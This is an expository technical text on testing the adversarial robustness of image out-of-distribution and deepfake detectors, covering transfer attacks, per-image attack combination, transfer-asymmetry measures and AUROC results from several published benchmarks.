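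An attack can show that a detector is vulnerable even if its loss doesn't fit the detector's score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the softmax loss to attack a version of HALO that detects OOD inputs by a relative Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't depend on how flat the softmax is. The "both" attack still lowered the average AUROC from 83.2 to 59.6, so they saw no need to design a better one. That is reasonable for testing whether attacks can harm the detector, but not for ranking this version against the others, because a loss that fits the distance might push the AUROC much lower.

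In a transfer test, the attack's loss has to fit only the source detector. For example, a tester can craft images on HALO by flattening or sharpening its softmax, then feed them unchanged to ATD's discriminator. A transferred attack can therefore reveal that the target's own attack used the wrong loss, even if the target's gradients are fine.

### What each result proves

The transferred images lie within the same budget, around the same originals, as the images from the target's own attack, so they too give an upper bound on the robust AUROC:

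$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{robust}} \;\le\; \min\big(\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}},\ \text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}}\big).$$

Even random noise within the budget would give a valid bound. The lowest bound is the most informative.

Suppose the target's AUROC is 70 under its own attack and 60 under the transferred one. The transfer gap is the transferred-attack AUROC minus the own-attack AUROC, here −10. A negative gap proves that, for at least one image, the target's own attack missed a more harmful perturbation within the budget. Lowering an OOD image's score or raising an ID image's score can never raise the AUROC, so if the target's own attack had moved every image's score at least as far in the harmful direction as the transferred attack did, its AUROC would have been no higher than 60.

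This argument involves no sampling error, because both attacks alter the same images and the same detector scores them. The exception is a detector whose scores vary randomly between runs, which needs averaging over many runs. A gap of −0.1 may only mean that PGD stopped slightly short of the worst perturbation, while a gap of −10 means the published AUROC is badly wrong.

A negative gap can result from gradient obfuscation, a wrong loss or poor optimisation. Changing the loss or adding steps and restarts can help identify which. Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded have something in common. For a detector, they might all be OOD images with scores so extreme that the gradient has vanished.

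Another option is to start PGD on the target from the transferred image instead of the original. If the attack now makes progress, the target has usable gradients near the transferred image, and the problem was around the original. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) develops a related idea for classifiers, steering the attack on one model with gradients from a second model that does not mask them. Its experiments suggest that label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully certain of the correct class, can mask gradients even in a network with no random or non-differentiable parts.

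If the gap is positive, the transferred attack did not improve the bound. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. A transfer test with a positive gap supports the defence only by showing that one attack, or a few, failed.

One network in the ImageNet experiments passed this kind of test but was not robust. It was one of several that Tramèr and colleagues trained partly on images crafted on other, fixed networks, to stop them from weakening their own training attacks. Its error was 43.3% under its own one-step attack and at most 33.4% under 20 transferred attacks, so the direct attack was now stronger, as it should be. But its error under stronger direct attacks was similar to that of the earlier adversarially trained network, which was 58.3% with two gradient steps and 64.8% with a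 random first step.

Poor transfer can also result from a mismatch between the two models. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, trained pairs of classifiers so that their gradients pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Attacks on one were then less likely to fool the other, though a direct attack could still succeed against either. Two detectors with different architectures and scores might have mismatched gradients by accident, and attacks may also transfer better in one direction than the other.

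### Combining attacks image by image

Even when the gap is positive, the attack made against the detector itself may have failed badly on some images. AUROC is calculated over all the images together, so successes on most of them can mask failures on a few.

Suppose two unaltered ID images have OOD scores of 0.3 and 0.5, and an OOD→ID attacker tries to lower the scores of two OOD images.

| Scores used | First OOD image | Second OOD image | AUROC |
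|---|---|---|---|
| Own attack | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 |
| Transferred attack | 0.9 | 0.4 | 75 |
| Lower score for each image | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25 |

The detector's own attack overestimates its robustness, even though it is the stronger attack by the first two AUROCs and the detector passes on that comparison. It left the second OOD image at 0.8, when a perturbation within the budget could lower the score to 0.4. If we take the lower score for each image, only one of the four ID–OOD pairs is still in the right order, with the second OOD image at 0.4 and the ID image at 0.3. The true robust AUROC is therefore at most 25, not 50.

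The combination is legitimate because the budget applies to each image separately. Nothing obliges an attacker to use the same method on every image. In general, with $a$ running over all the attacks tried, the scores to use are

$$g_{\text{worst}}(x_{\text{out}}) = \min_a g\big(a(x_{\text{out}})\big), \qquad g_{\text{worst}}(x_{\text{in}}) = \max_a g\big(a(x_{\text{in}})\big).$$

For a "both" attack, one computes the AUROC from these two sets of scores. For a one-sided attack, the unattacked set keeps its clean scores. No other choice among the perturbations already found can give a lower AUROC, because each image's most harmful score is the attacker's best choice regardless of the other images. The list of attacks should also include the clean image, because a transferred perturbation sometimes makes an OOD image easier to detect.

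Carlini and colleagues also recommend this approach for classifiers, taking the worst result for each image and then averaging, instead of averaging each attack's results and reporting the worst average. Croce and Hein (2020) build it into AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, and note that two attacks can leave a classifier with similar accuracy while succeeding on different images. Carlini and colleagues add that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image result, so the drop from 50 to 25 in the example is much larger than one should usually expect.

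A transfer test should report the per-image AUROC, because the fourth step has already produced the scores and the calculation takes seconds. It would also help to report the share of images on which the transferred attack did more harm than the attack made against the detector itself. Lyons Keenan and colleagues stored their images and scored them with both detectors, but reported a separate AUROC for each attack.

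The combined AUROC describes an attacker who can see the target's scores and use them to choose between the two attacks. For an attacker without that access, the plain transferred AUROC is the relevant number. Any second attempt lowers the combined AUROC a little, even if it only repeats the target's own attack from a different random start. A fair comparison therefore combines the target's own attack with the transferred attack and, separately, with a repeat of itself. If the transferred attack lowers the AUROC by much more than the repeat does, it has found perturbations that the target's own attack tends to miss.

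## Why attacks transfer unequally and how to measure it

An attack from detector A may badly damage detector B even though an attack from B barely affects A. For example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found unequal transfer between HALO and ATD on CIFAR. Unequal transfer alone doesn't show that A is more robust, because B may be a poor source of attacks or the two detectors may be sensitive to different pixels.

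### What makes an attack transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies three factors that affect transfer. The paper studies classifiers, but its argument applies to any score that has a gradient.

- **The size of the target's gradient.** If the target's loss changes quickly with the pixels, a given perturbation can do more damage, whichever model it came from.
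- **The alignment of the two gradients.** If the source's gradient and the target's gradient point in similar directions, a change that harms the source also harms the target.
- **The variability of the source's loss.** PGD climbs toward a peak in the source's loss. If that peak exists only because of quirks in the source's training data, the target probably doesn't share it.

They measure variability as the variance of the source's loss $\ell$ at an image, over different training sets $D$ from the same distribution:

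$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big]^2.$$

To test this, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using a simple and a complex version of each of six learning methods. Source and target models were trained on separate images. The simpler sources had less variable losses and produced attacks that transferred better, even when they were trained on only a fifth of the data. Gradient alignment also correlated with how much damage the transferred attack did relative to the direct one.

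Gradient size calls for more caution as a measure of vulnerability. Demontis and colleagues compare it only between models that use the same learning method, and one of their logistic classifiers had the largest gradients without being the most vulnerable. Gradient size is also hard to compare between detectors, because multiplying every score by ten makes the gradient ten times larger but leaves the AUROC unchanged. A detector's gradient is therefore large or small only relative to the distance between its ID and OOD scores.

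### The first-order calculation

The first two factors come from approximating each score as linear near the original image. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the pixel gradients of the quantity the attacker wants to raise on detectors A and B. In an OOD→ID attack, this quantity is the negative of the OOD score. A small change $\delta$ to the image raises the quantity on B by about $\delta \cdot g_B$.

Take first a budget in Euclidean distance, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. The best attack on A goes straight along A's gradient, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_A / \|g_A\|_2$. B's own attack would go along $g_B$ and achieve $\varepsilon \|g_B\|_2$. Dividing the damage that A's attack does to B by the damage of B's own attack gives

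$$\frac{\varepsilon\, g_A \cdot g_B / \|g_A\|_2}{\varepsilon\, \|g_B\|_2} = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|_2\,\|g_B\|_2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Swapping A and B changes nothing, so the relative damage is the same both ways. The absolute damage can still differ, because it also depends on the size of the target's gradient.

With a budget per pixel, which is the usual choice for OOD detectors, the best attack on A moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. B's own attack achieves $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in $g_B$, so the relative damage from A to B is

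$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(g_A)\cdot g_B}{\sum_i |g_{B,i}|}.$$

This formula treats the two detectors differently. The source contributes only the signs of its gradient, while the target also contributes the sizes.

A two-pixel example shows the effect. Let $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $g_B = (1, -2)$. The cosine is $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ in both directions. With a per-pixel budget, A's attack brightens both pixels, which changes B by $1 - 2 = -1$ out of a possible 3. B's attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which changes A by $3 - 1 = 2$ out of a possible 4.

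| | From A to B | From B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Relative damage, Euclidean budget | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Relative damage, per-pixel budget | −0.33 | 0.50 |

The attack from B is half as effective against A as A's own attack would be, while the attack from A backfires and makes the input easier for B to classify correctly. Changing the first pixel moves both detectors' scores in the same direction, but changing the second moves them in opposite directions, and B's score is most sensitive to the second pixel. The unequal transfer is not due to masked gradients or a careless attack.

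The difference can be much larger in a full image. Suppose that A is sensitive to only 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, and that B is equally sensitive to all of them. Suppose also that the two gradients agree in sign on those 100 values, and that A's tiny gradient elsewhere has random signs. B's attack then does almost as much damage to A as A's own attack. A's attack does only about 3% as much damage to B as B's own attack, because its useful part covers 100 of 3,072 values and the rest roughly cancels out. The cosine between the gradients is about 0.18 whichever detector is the source. A detector that relies on a few pixels can therefore be vulnerable to transferred attacks even when its own attacks transfer poorly.

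Demontis and colleagues tested the alignment idea using Euclidean budgets and budgets on the total change, so their experiments don't show how well the per-pixel formula predicts transfer between real networks.

### Curvature, source quality and score functions

At first order, $\rho_{AB}$ can never exceed 1, because B's own attack is by definition the best one when B's loss is linear. Negative transfer gaps nevertheless occur, so the linear approximation must sometimes fail. Demontis and colleagues saw such gaps in attacks that corrupt a model's training data, where an attack crafted on a source model sometimes did more damage to the target than one crafted on the target itself. They suggest that a smoother source can lead the attack to a better local maximum of the target's loss.

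The picture fails because of curvature. PGD moves to the edge of the budget, where the gradient may differ considerably from the gradient at the original image. The one-pixel detector with a ReLU unit is an extreme case. At the original image, the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero, so they provide no information about the slope further out.

Properties of the source model other than masked gradients can also weaken transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on the chance of transfer that rises when the source is more accurate, easier to fool and smoother, and when its gradients are closer to the target's. In its CIFAR-10 experiments with a perturbation limit of 8/255, attacks from an ordinary source fooled a network called VGG16 71.4% of the time. The rate fell to 44.8% when the source was trained with mild label smoothing,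 and rose to 94.1% when it was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

Attacks can transfer unequally even between two detectors built on the same network, because their score functions differ. For example, a network might have two input pixels and two classes, with the pixel values as logits. One detector uses the energy score and the other uses maximum softmax probability. For an OOD image with softmax output (0.6, 0.4), an OOD→ID attack on the energy score raises both logits by the same amount, since that always lowers the energy. This leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the attack does no damage to the softmax detector. The attack on the softmax detector raises the larger logit and lowers the smaller one, which does $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ of the possible damage to the energy detector.

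*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests six real networks that compare two satellite photographs of the same place and report which areas have changed and what each has changed into. It attacks all six with the same PGD settings and varies only the loss. When the loss targeted the changed-or-unchanged output, the score for that output fell by 70% to 86%. When the loss targeted the full description of the change, the score for that description fell by 85% to 90%, but the changed-or-unchanged score fell by only 23% to 32%. An attack on one OOD score may likewise do much less damage to another.

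### Slightly robust sources

Adversarial training changes both the curvature and the direction of a source's gradients, so it could help or hurt transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that as they increased the budget used in training, attacks from the source at first transferred better and then worse.

They explain this as a trade-off. Adversarial training penalises curvature, and most of the gain in smoothness comes at small training budgets. As the budget grows, the source's gradients steadily become less like those of an ordinary target. They hypothesise that this happens because the attacked training images no longer resemble natural ones.

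If smoothness explains the advantage of an adversarially trained source, that advantage should grow as the target model differs more from the source. The attacks' success rates against VGG16 mostly fit this prediction. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Attack budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary source (%) | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained source (%) | ImageNette, ordinary source (%) | ImageNette, adversarially trained source (%) |
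|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 42.3 | 50.3 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| 8/255 | 71.4 | 82.7 | 28.7 | 52.1 |
| 16/255 | 90.6 | 95.8 | 61.7 | 96.5 |

On CIFAR-10 the advantage shrank at 16/255, but the ordinary source already had little room for improvement there. Against another CIFAR-10 target, DenseNet121, the adversarially trained source did worse than the ordinary one at 4/255 (65.3% compared with 70.7%) and equally well at 16/255.

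*Everywhere Attack* (2025) also reports that attacks aimed at a particular wrong label transfer better from slightly robust source models, an idea it credits to Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon. Its robust source models were trained with a Euclidean perturbation budget of only 0.01.

The target's training matters as much as the source's. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers as sources and as targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) ran nine attacks on a pool of 181 models, using defended models from a public leaderboard. The table shows the accuracy that targets kept in the first study and the error that attacks added in the second, where the defended source shown is the one with median robustness.

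| Source | Target | Accuracy left, Awad and colleagues, ImageNet at 16/255 (%) | Error added, Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (points) | Error added, Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet at 4/255 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.9 | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary | Defended | 48.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Ordinary | 26.6 | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Defended | Defended | 13.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

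Awad et al. and Fenaux et al. both found that defended sources work better against defended targets. Against ordinary targets, Awad et al. found defended sources somewhat better, while Fenaux et al. found them far worse. The two teams used different attacks, but their different perturbation budgets may explain part of the disagreement. On ImageNet, Awad et al. allowed changes four times as large as Fenaux et al. did, and Zhang et al. found that smooth sources gained the most at larger budgets.

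For CIFAR-10, the second and third rows show that exchanging attacks between two models can be misleading. Attacks from ordinary models added 2.5 points of error to defended models, and attacks in the other direction added 20.9. Part of the defended models' apparent robustness came from a badly matched source, since attacks from defended models added 9.0 points to defended targets, over three times as much as attacks from ordinary models. HALO, ATD and ALOE all use adversarial training, so an ordinary detector is probably a weak source for testing them.

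It's less clear whether a more robust source is better than a less robust one. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten defended CIFAR-10 models spread across the range of robustness and used each to attack the other defended models. The correlation between a source's robustness and the success of its attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack, and they concluded that the source's robustness matters little. But with only ten sources, a correlation of 0.5 could be chance or a real effect of moderate size.

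### Transfer gap, transfer share and direction

The theory measures damage in units of the target's score, whereas experiments on detectors report AUROCs. The transfer gap is simply the difference between two of these. The transfer share is closer to the relative damage in the theory:

$$\text{transfer share} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{own}}}.$$

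A share of 0 means the transferred attack did no damage, and a share of 1 means it did as much as the target's own attack. If that attack does any damage, a share above 1 is equivalent to a negative gap.

To compare directions, one subtracts the value for B's attack on A from the value for A's attack on B. The answer depends heavily on which value one subtracts, as these invented detectors show:

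| | Attack from A on B | Attack from B on A |
|---|---|---|
| Target's clean AUROC | 85 | 95 |
| AUROC under its own attack | 70 | 35 |
| AUROC under the transferred attack | 76 | 77 |
| AUROC lost to the transferred attack | 9 | 18 |
| Transfer gap | 6 | 42 |
| Transfer share | 60% | 30% |

The final AUROCs are almost equal, so a table listing only those would make the attacks appear to transfer equally well. The attack from B causes twice the loss in points, but the attack from A has twice the transfer share. All three comparisons are correct, but they serve different purposes. Users can judge from the points lost how much harm an outsider's attack could do, while testers can judge from the share how closely the transferred attack matches one made directly against the target.

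Each measure also has its own distortion. The final AUROC and the points lost depend on the clean AUROC, since a detector that starts at 95 can lose more points than one that starts at 60. The gap mostly reflects the damage from the target's own attack. A's gap could reach 60, but B loses only 15 points to its own attack, so its gap can't exceed 15 unless the transferred images are easier for B than clean ones.

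The share corrects for both problems, but it depends on the attack made directly on the target detector, which is what a transfer test is supposed to check. If B masks its gradients and a proper attack would have lowered its AUROC to 40, the attack from A did 9 of 45 points of damage, and the share is 20% instead of 60%. This reverses the comparison between directions, because the share in the other direction is 30%.

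A small denominator also makes the share unstable. If a detector loses 2 points to its own attack and 4 to a transferred one, its share is 200%, though both losses may be little more than noise. Averaging shares across datasets makes this worse. If the same detector loses 40 points to its own attack and 20 to the transferred one on a second OOD dataset, its share there is 50%, and the average of the two shares is 125%. Dividing the total losses instead gives 24/42, or 57%, which is more sensible. Either figure should appear next to the AUROCs behind it.

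### Why two detectors are not enough

No measure of direction can show whether an asymmetry comes from the source or the target. If an attack from A lowers B's performance by 10 points and an attack from B lowers A's by 30, B may be the more resistant target, or the two may be equally resistant and A may be the worse source.

A simple model makes the problem explicit. Let the damage from A to B be the sum of A's strength as a source, $s_A$, and B's vulnerability as a target, $v_B$. The difference between the directions is then

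$$(s_A + v_B) - (s_B + v_A) = (s_A - s_B) + (v_B - v_A).$$

The experiment measures only the total, here −20. A difference of −20 in either source strength or vulnerability would fully explain it. We can't distinguish these explanations by looking at the detectors' own attacks if one of the detectors may be masking its gradients.

A third detector, C, helps show whether A is a poor source of attacks or B is a resistant target. If A loses 30 points to C's attacks and B loses only 10, that suggests B is resistant. If A and B lose the same amount to C's attacks, but C loses 30 points to attacks from B and 10 to attacks from A, A is the poor source. With many detectors, one can put the drops in a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target. A low row average points to a poor source, and a low column average points to a resistant target. When comparing two particular detectors,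 it's best to average only over the others, so that both are measured against the same set.

The model still doesn't account for pairs of detectors that are unusually similar. A single extra detector can therefore give misleading results if it closely resembles A or B, and experiments with larger pools suggest that such similarity is common.

### RAID and architecture families

The best examples of such matrices come from detectors of AI-generated and manipulated images. These detectors learn from examples of both classes, unlike OOD detectors, which have to flag kinds of input they may never have seen. The methods of comparison still apply to OOD detection, but the numbers may differ.

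In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They attacked seven detectors with PGD and tested the images from each attack on the other six. They altered both real and generated pictures, as in a "both" attack. The table shows the percentage drop in each target's AUROC from its clean value at a budget of 16/255. This measure corrects for differences in clean AUROC, but not for differences in how much damage each target suffers when attacked directly. The drops from direct attacks are in brackets, and the averages exclude them.

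| Source | O23 | K24 | Ch24C | Co23 | W20 | Ch24CN | Ca24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O23 | (100) | 92 | 95 | 4 | 6 | 22 | 29 | 41 |
| K24 | 78 | (94) | 89 | 4 | 4 | 52 | 32 | 43 |
| Ch24C | 92 | 95 | (100) | 4 | 4 | 46 | 28 | 45 |
| Co23 | 10 | 41 | 8 | (100) | 99 | 91 | 59 | 51 |
| W20 | 7 | 35 | 2 | 93 | (100) | 66 | 57 | 43 |
| Ch24CN | 3 | 27 | 17 | 8 | 4 | (97) | 35 | 16 |
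| Ca24 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | (100) | 7 |
| Average | 32 | 52 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 47 | 40 | |

O23, K24 and Ch24C all use features from CLIP, a large pretrained network. Attacks transferred among these three remove at least 78% of the AUROC. Co23 and W20 are closely related convolutional networks, and attacks transferred between them remove at least 93%. Attacks transferred from the CLIP detectors to Co23 and W20 remove at most 6%. Training data doesn't explain this pattern, because O23 was trained on the same dataset as Co23 and W20, while K24 and Ch24C were not.

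Co23 and W20 are not resistant, since each collapses when the attack comes from the other. Their column averages are the lowest, at 20% each, because most of the pool consists of detectors unlike them. The row averages are more useful here. Ca24 is a very poor source, at 7%, although the attack on Ca24 itself succeeded completely. Ca24 evaluates an image in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so perhaps the attack exploits fine details that the other detectors do not use.

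The most unequal pair is Co23 and Ch24CN. The attack from Co23 removes 90.8% of Ch24CN's AUROC, while the attack in the other direction removes 7.7%, a difference of 83 points. Averaged over the other five detectors, Co23 is a stronger source than Ch24CN by 26 points, and Ch24CN is a more vulnerable target than Co23 by 16. Together, these gaps account for about half the difference. Without W20, a close relative of Co23, the gaps become 9 points for the source and 27 for the target. Both detectors therefore contribute to the asymmetry, but seven detectors don't give a stable estimate of how much each contributes.

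The matrix also contains real negative transfer gaps. K24's AUROC was 5 under its own attack and 4 under the attack from Ch24C. At twice the budget, 32/255, its AUROC was 7 under its own attack and 1 under the attack from Ch24C. K24's own attack therefore got weaker as the budget doubled. The best possible attack can't do that, so a longer or better-tuned one would probably have lowered the AUROC further. K24 doesn't look robust under either attack, but an equally flawed attack on a stronger detector could easily make its defence look successful.

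Random noise is a useful baseline for transferred attacks. Eddoubi and colleagues added Gaussian noise, clipped to the same budgets, and it reduced AUROC by 10% to 16% on average, depending on the budget. Seventeen of the 42 transferred attacks did less damage than the noise. Noise surely affects some detectors more than others, but an attack that does no more damage than noise hardly tests the target's robustness.

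If testers attack several source detectors at once, they don't need to know in advance which one suits the target. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six detectors together and tested the seventh, the seventh lost between 55% and 98% of its AUROC. The combined attack didn't always beat the best single source. Against W20, it removed 74% of the AUROC, while the attack from Co23 alone removed 99%.

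### Sixty deepfake detectors

A larger matrix can separate the reasons two detectors are compatible. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Each detector served as both source and target, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs.

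They altered 2,000 manipulated images on each source, within a perturbation budget of 8/255, to make detectors accept them as authentic. This is the counterpart of an OOD→ID attack. One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, looks for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. They counted an attack as successful when a target that had flagged the manipulated image accepted it after the alteration.

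To measure compatibility, they compared pairs that shared a feature against pairs that did not, holding the other features fixed. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points.

| Feature shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family only (convolutional or Transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

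All eight differences are statistically significant. Sharing the exact design mattered most for AutoAttack, and sharing pretraining or training images mattered most for CW-EOT. So the best source depends on the attack as well as the target, and a matrix from one attack may not predict the results of another.

Mamede and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better in one direction between two groups of detectors, $U$ and $V$. They took the success rate from each detector in $U$ to each detector in $V$, subtracted the rate for the same pair in reverse, and averaged the results:

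$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in U,\; b \in V}\big(\text{success}_{ab} - \text{success}_{ba}\big).$$

Because of the pairing, each difference involves the same two detectors. But the differences are not independent, because each detector appears in many pairs. Treating the 900 pairs as separate experiments would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Mamede and colleagues therefore recalculated the average 60 times, each time leaving out one detector as both source and target, and used the variation to estimate the uncertainty. They also corrected for running 19 tests. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals before that correction.

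| Direction, compared with its reverse | AutoAttack (points) | CW-EOT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From Transformers to convolutional networks | −2.3 (−4.5 to −0.1) | 0.9 (−7.3 to 9.1) |
| From face-recognition pretraining to ImageNet pretraining | 0.9 (−2.1 to 3.9) | 6.0 (−1.3 to 13.2) |
| From training on all manipulations to training on one kind | 0.3 (−5.2 to 5.8) | 0.8 (−14.9 to 16.5) |

None of the six differences is significant after the correction. For AutoAttack, any consistent difference between these groups is probably small. The intervals for CW-EOT are wide enough to include a difference of 10 points or more. Individual pairs may still be very unequal when the group average is close to zero. Some of that inequality may be due to chance, because each detector comes from a single training run.

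A group average has the same ambiguity as a single pair. If Transformers were 5 points stronger as sources and 5 points more vulnerable as targets, the two effects would cancel and $\Delta$ would be zero. A full analysis would need to estimate the two effects separately, for instance by attacking both groups from the same sources.

Mamede and colleagues found that AutoAttack succeeded on 99.8% of images against the source itself, but on an average of 7.2% against all the other targets. For CW-EOT, the transferred average was 19.5%. They then combined the attacks image by image, counting a success if any eligible source and either attack fooled the target. The success rate was 96.4%, or 64.5% when they excluded every source that used the target's exact design or had been trained on all the target's manipulated training images.

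These totals allow dozens of attempts at each image, so they overstate the danger from an attacker who has only one. But a tester who relied on a single badly chosen source would have missed most of the vulnerable images.

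## What detectors score on CIFAR under attacks made for them

Three teams have produced the main sets of AUROCs for detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under attacks made for each detector. A transfer test is meant to check these figures. Each team retested its rivals' detectors with PGD and found that its own new detector was the most robust.

### The 2022 retest

Earlier tests of robust detectors often used a tiny perturbation budget, attacked only the OOD images, or attacked the class label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested both defended and undefended detectors against harder attacks. They aimed PGD at each detector's score, with a budget of 8/255, and attacked in all three directions. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, averaged over eight OOD sets.

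| Detector and score | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, Mahalanobis | 77.1 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 23.2 |
| HAT classifier, Mahalanobis | 78.9 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 36.9 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

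Under the "both" attack, no detector older than ATD scored 50 or more with either CIFAR dataset as the ID set. HAT classifiers scored highest among them, with 41.5 on CIFAR-10 and 36.3 on CIFAR-100. Attacks in a single direction lowered scores less, and several adversarially trained detectors still scored between 50 and 67.

The low scores are solid evidence of vulnerability, but ATD's 69.3 is only an upper bound on its robustness. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD harder than the others, with 100 steps instead of 10, so the comparison between detectors doesn't obviously favour ATD. But the choice of OOD sets probably raised ATD's average, because the eight sets include handwritten digits and household objects but not CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like those in CIFAR-10.

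Most of ATD's robustness comes from the adversarially trained network that supplies its features. Replacing that network with an ordinary one lowered the AUROC under "both" to 2.9. With the robust network kept but the discriminator trained without attacks, the AUROC was still 51.1.

### One benchmark for seven detectors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues set out to compare detectors on equal terms. They trained seven of them with a common procedure, using ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, and 50 passes through the data. They gave ATD a feature network trained without extra images, because the version its designers tested had benefited from a large additional dataset that the other methods lacked. The test attack was PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 8/255, and the OOD data were the six sets that OpenOOD pairs with CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set:

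| Detector | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 90.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| ATOM | 91.39 | 3.33 | 49.76 | 0.11 |
| TRADES | 71.74 | 57.33 | 58.60 | 44.45 |
| ALOE | 73.78 | 50.80 | 53.70 | 31.93 |
| OSAD | 74.54 | 51.77 | 54.86 | 33.23 |
| ATD | 80.11 | 53.64 | 60.49 | 34.95 |
| HALO | 83.44 | 66.86 | 67.51 | 48.85 |

Outlier exposure without adversarial training is among the best detectors on clean images and the worst under attack. Its AUROC falls to 0.01 out of 100, which means it ranks only about one ID–OOD pair in ten thousand correctly. HALO is the most robust in all three directions, but its AUROC under "both" is slightly below 50.

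HALO also makes many errors at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to get 95% of one kind of image right, it misjudges 57% of the other kind when the images are clean and 84% under the "both" attack, compared with 95% for random scores.

The result for TRADES is more surprising, because it trains on no OOD images. It has the lowest clean AUROC in the table but the second-highest under "both", ahead of ALOE, OSAD and ATD, which were designed for robust detection. TRADES also comes second under "both" on every other OOD set except MNIST.

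Outliers can still be useful in training. HALO extends TRADES by adding outliers and attacks on them, and this addition accounts for most of its gain. In a separate comparison, averaged over the six OOD sets, TRADES scored 46.3 under "both", HALO without its helper term scored 58.8, and full HALO scored 60.4.

### ATOM's robustness in one direction

ATOM's scores depend heavily on which images the attacker can change. It never trains on attacked ID images, so its training does not prevent a small change to a picture of a horse from raising the probability of the extra OOD class. The ID→OOD attack makes such changes and reduces the AUROC to 3.33.

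Lyons Keenan and colleagues showed the same effect in a two-dimensional toy problem with two squares of ID points and two squares of outliers. A small network trained with attacks on only the ID points or only the outliers resisted attacks on that group but not on the other. Only the network trained with both kinds of attack resisted both, although a perfect solution was possible in every case.

Even when attacked in the direction it was trained for, ATOM scores 49.76 on CIFAR-100, which is no better than guessing. It scores higher on OOD sets that look less like CIFAR-10, with 76.81 on Textures and 89.15 on MNIST under the same attack.

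Under "both", ATOM's AUROC is below 3 on all six OOD sets. A paper that tested only OOD→ID attacks would miss this and could present ATOM as a strong defence. Under those attacks, ATOM even beats ATD on Textures, where ATD scores 72.89. In the road-sign example, an attacker would often fail to make ATOM accept a strange texture as a road sign, but would nearly always succeed in making it reject real signs.

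### The MNIST exception

MNIST is the only OOD set on which HALO isn't the most robust detector.

| Detector, with MNIST as OOD | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | 99.57 | 96.63 | 99.37 | 95.46 |
| HALO | 92.33 | 82.36 | 89.02 | 77.10 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that ATD's unstable training produces a detector overfitted to MNIST, a simple dataset. Overfitting is an odd name for it, since MNIST wasn't among ATD's training outliers, but ATD does give the digits extreme scores. The ID→OOD attack changes only the CIFAR-10 pictures, whichever OOD set they are then compared with. After that attack, the digits still outscore the altered CIFAR-10 pictures in nearly 97% of pairs, compared with 54% to 67% for the other five OOD sets.

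The OOD→ID attack barely changed ATD's AUROC on MNIST. The AUROC alone doesn't show whether a change of 8/255 is too small to make ATD mistake a digit for a photograph, or whether PGD had no useful gradient to follow.

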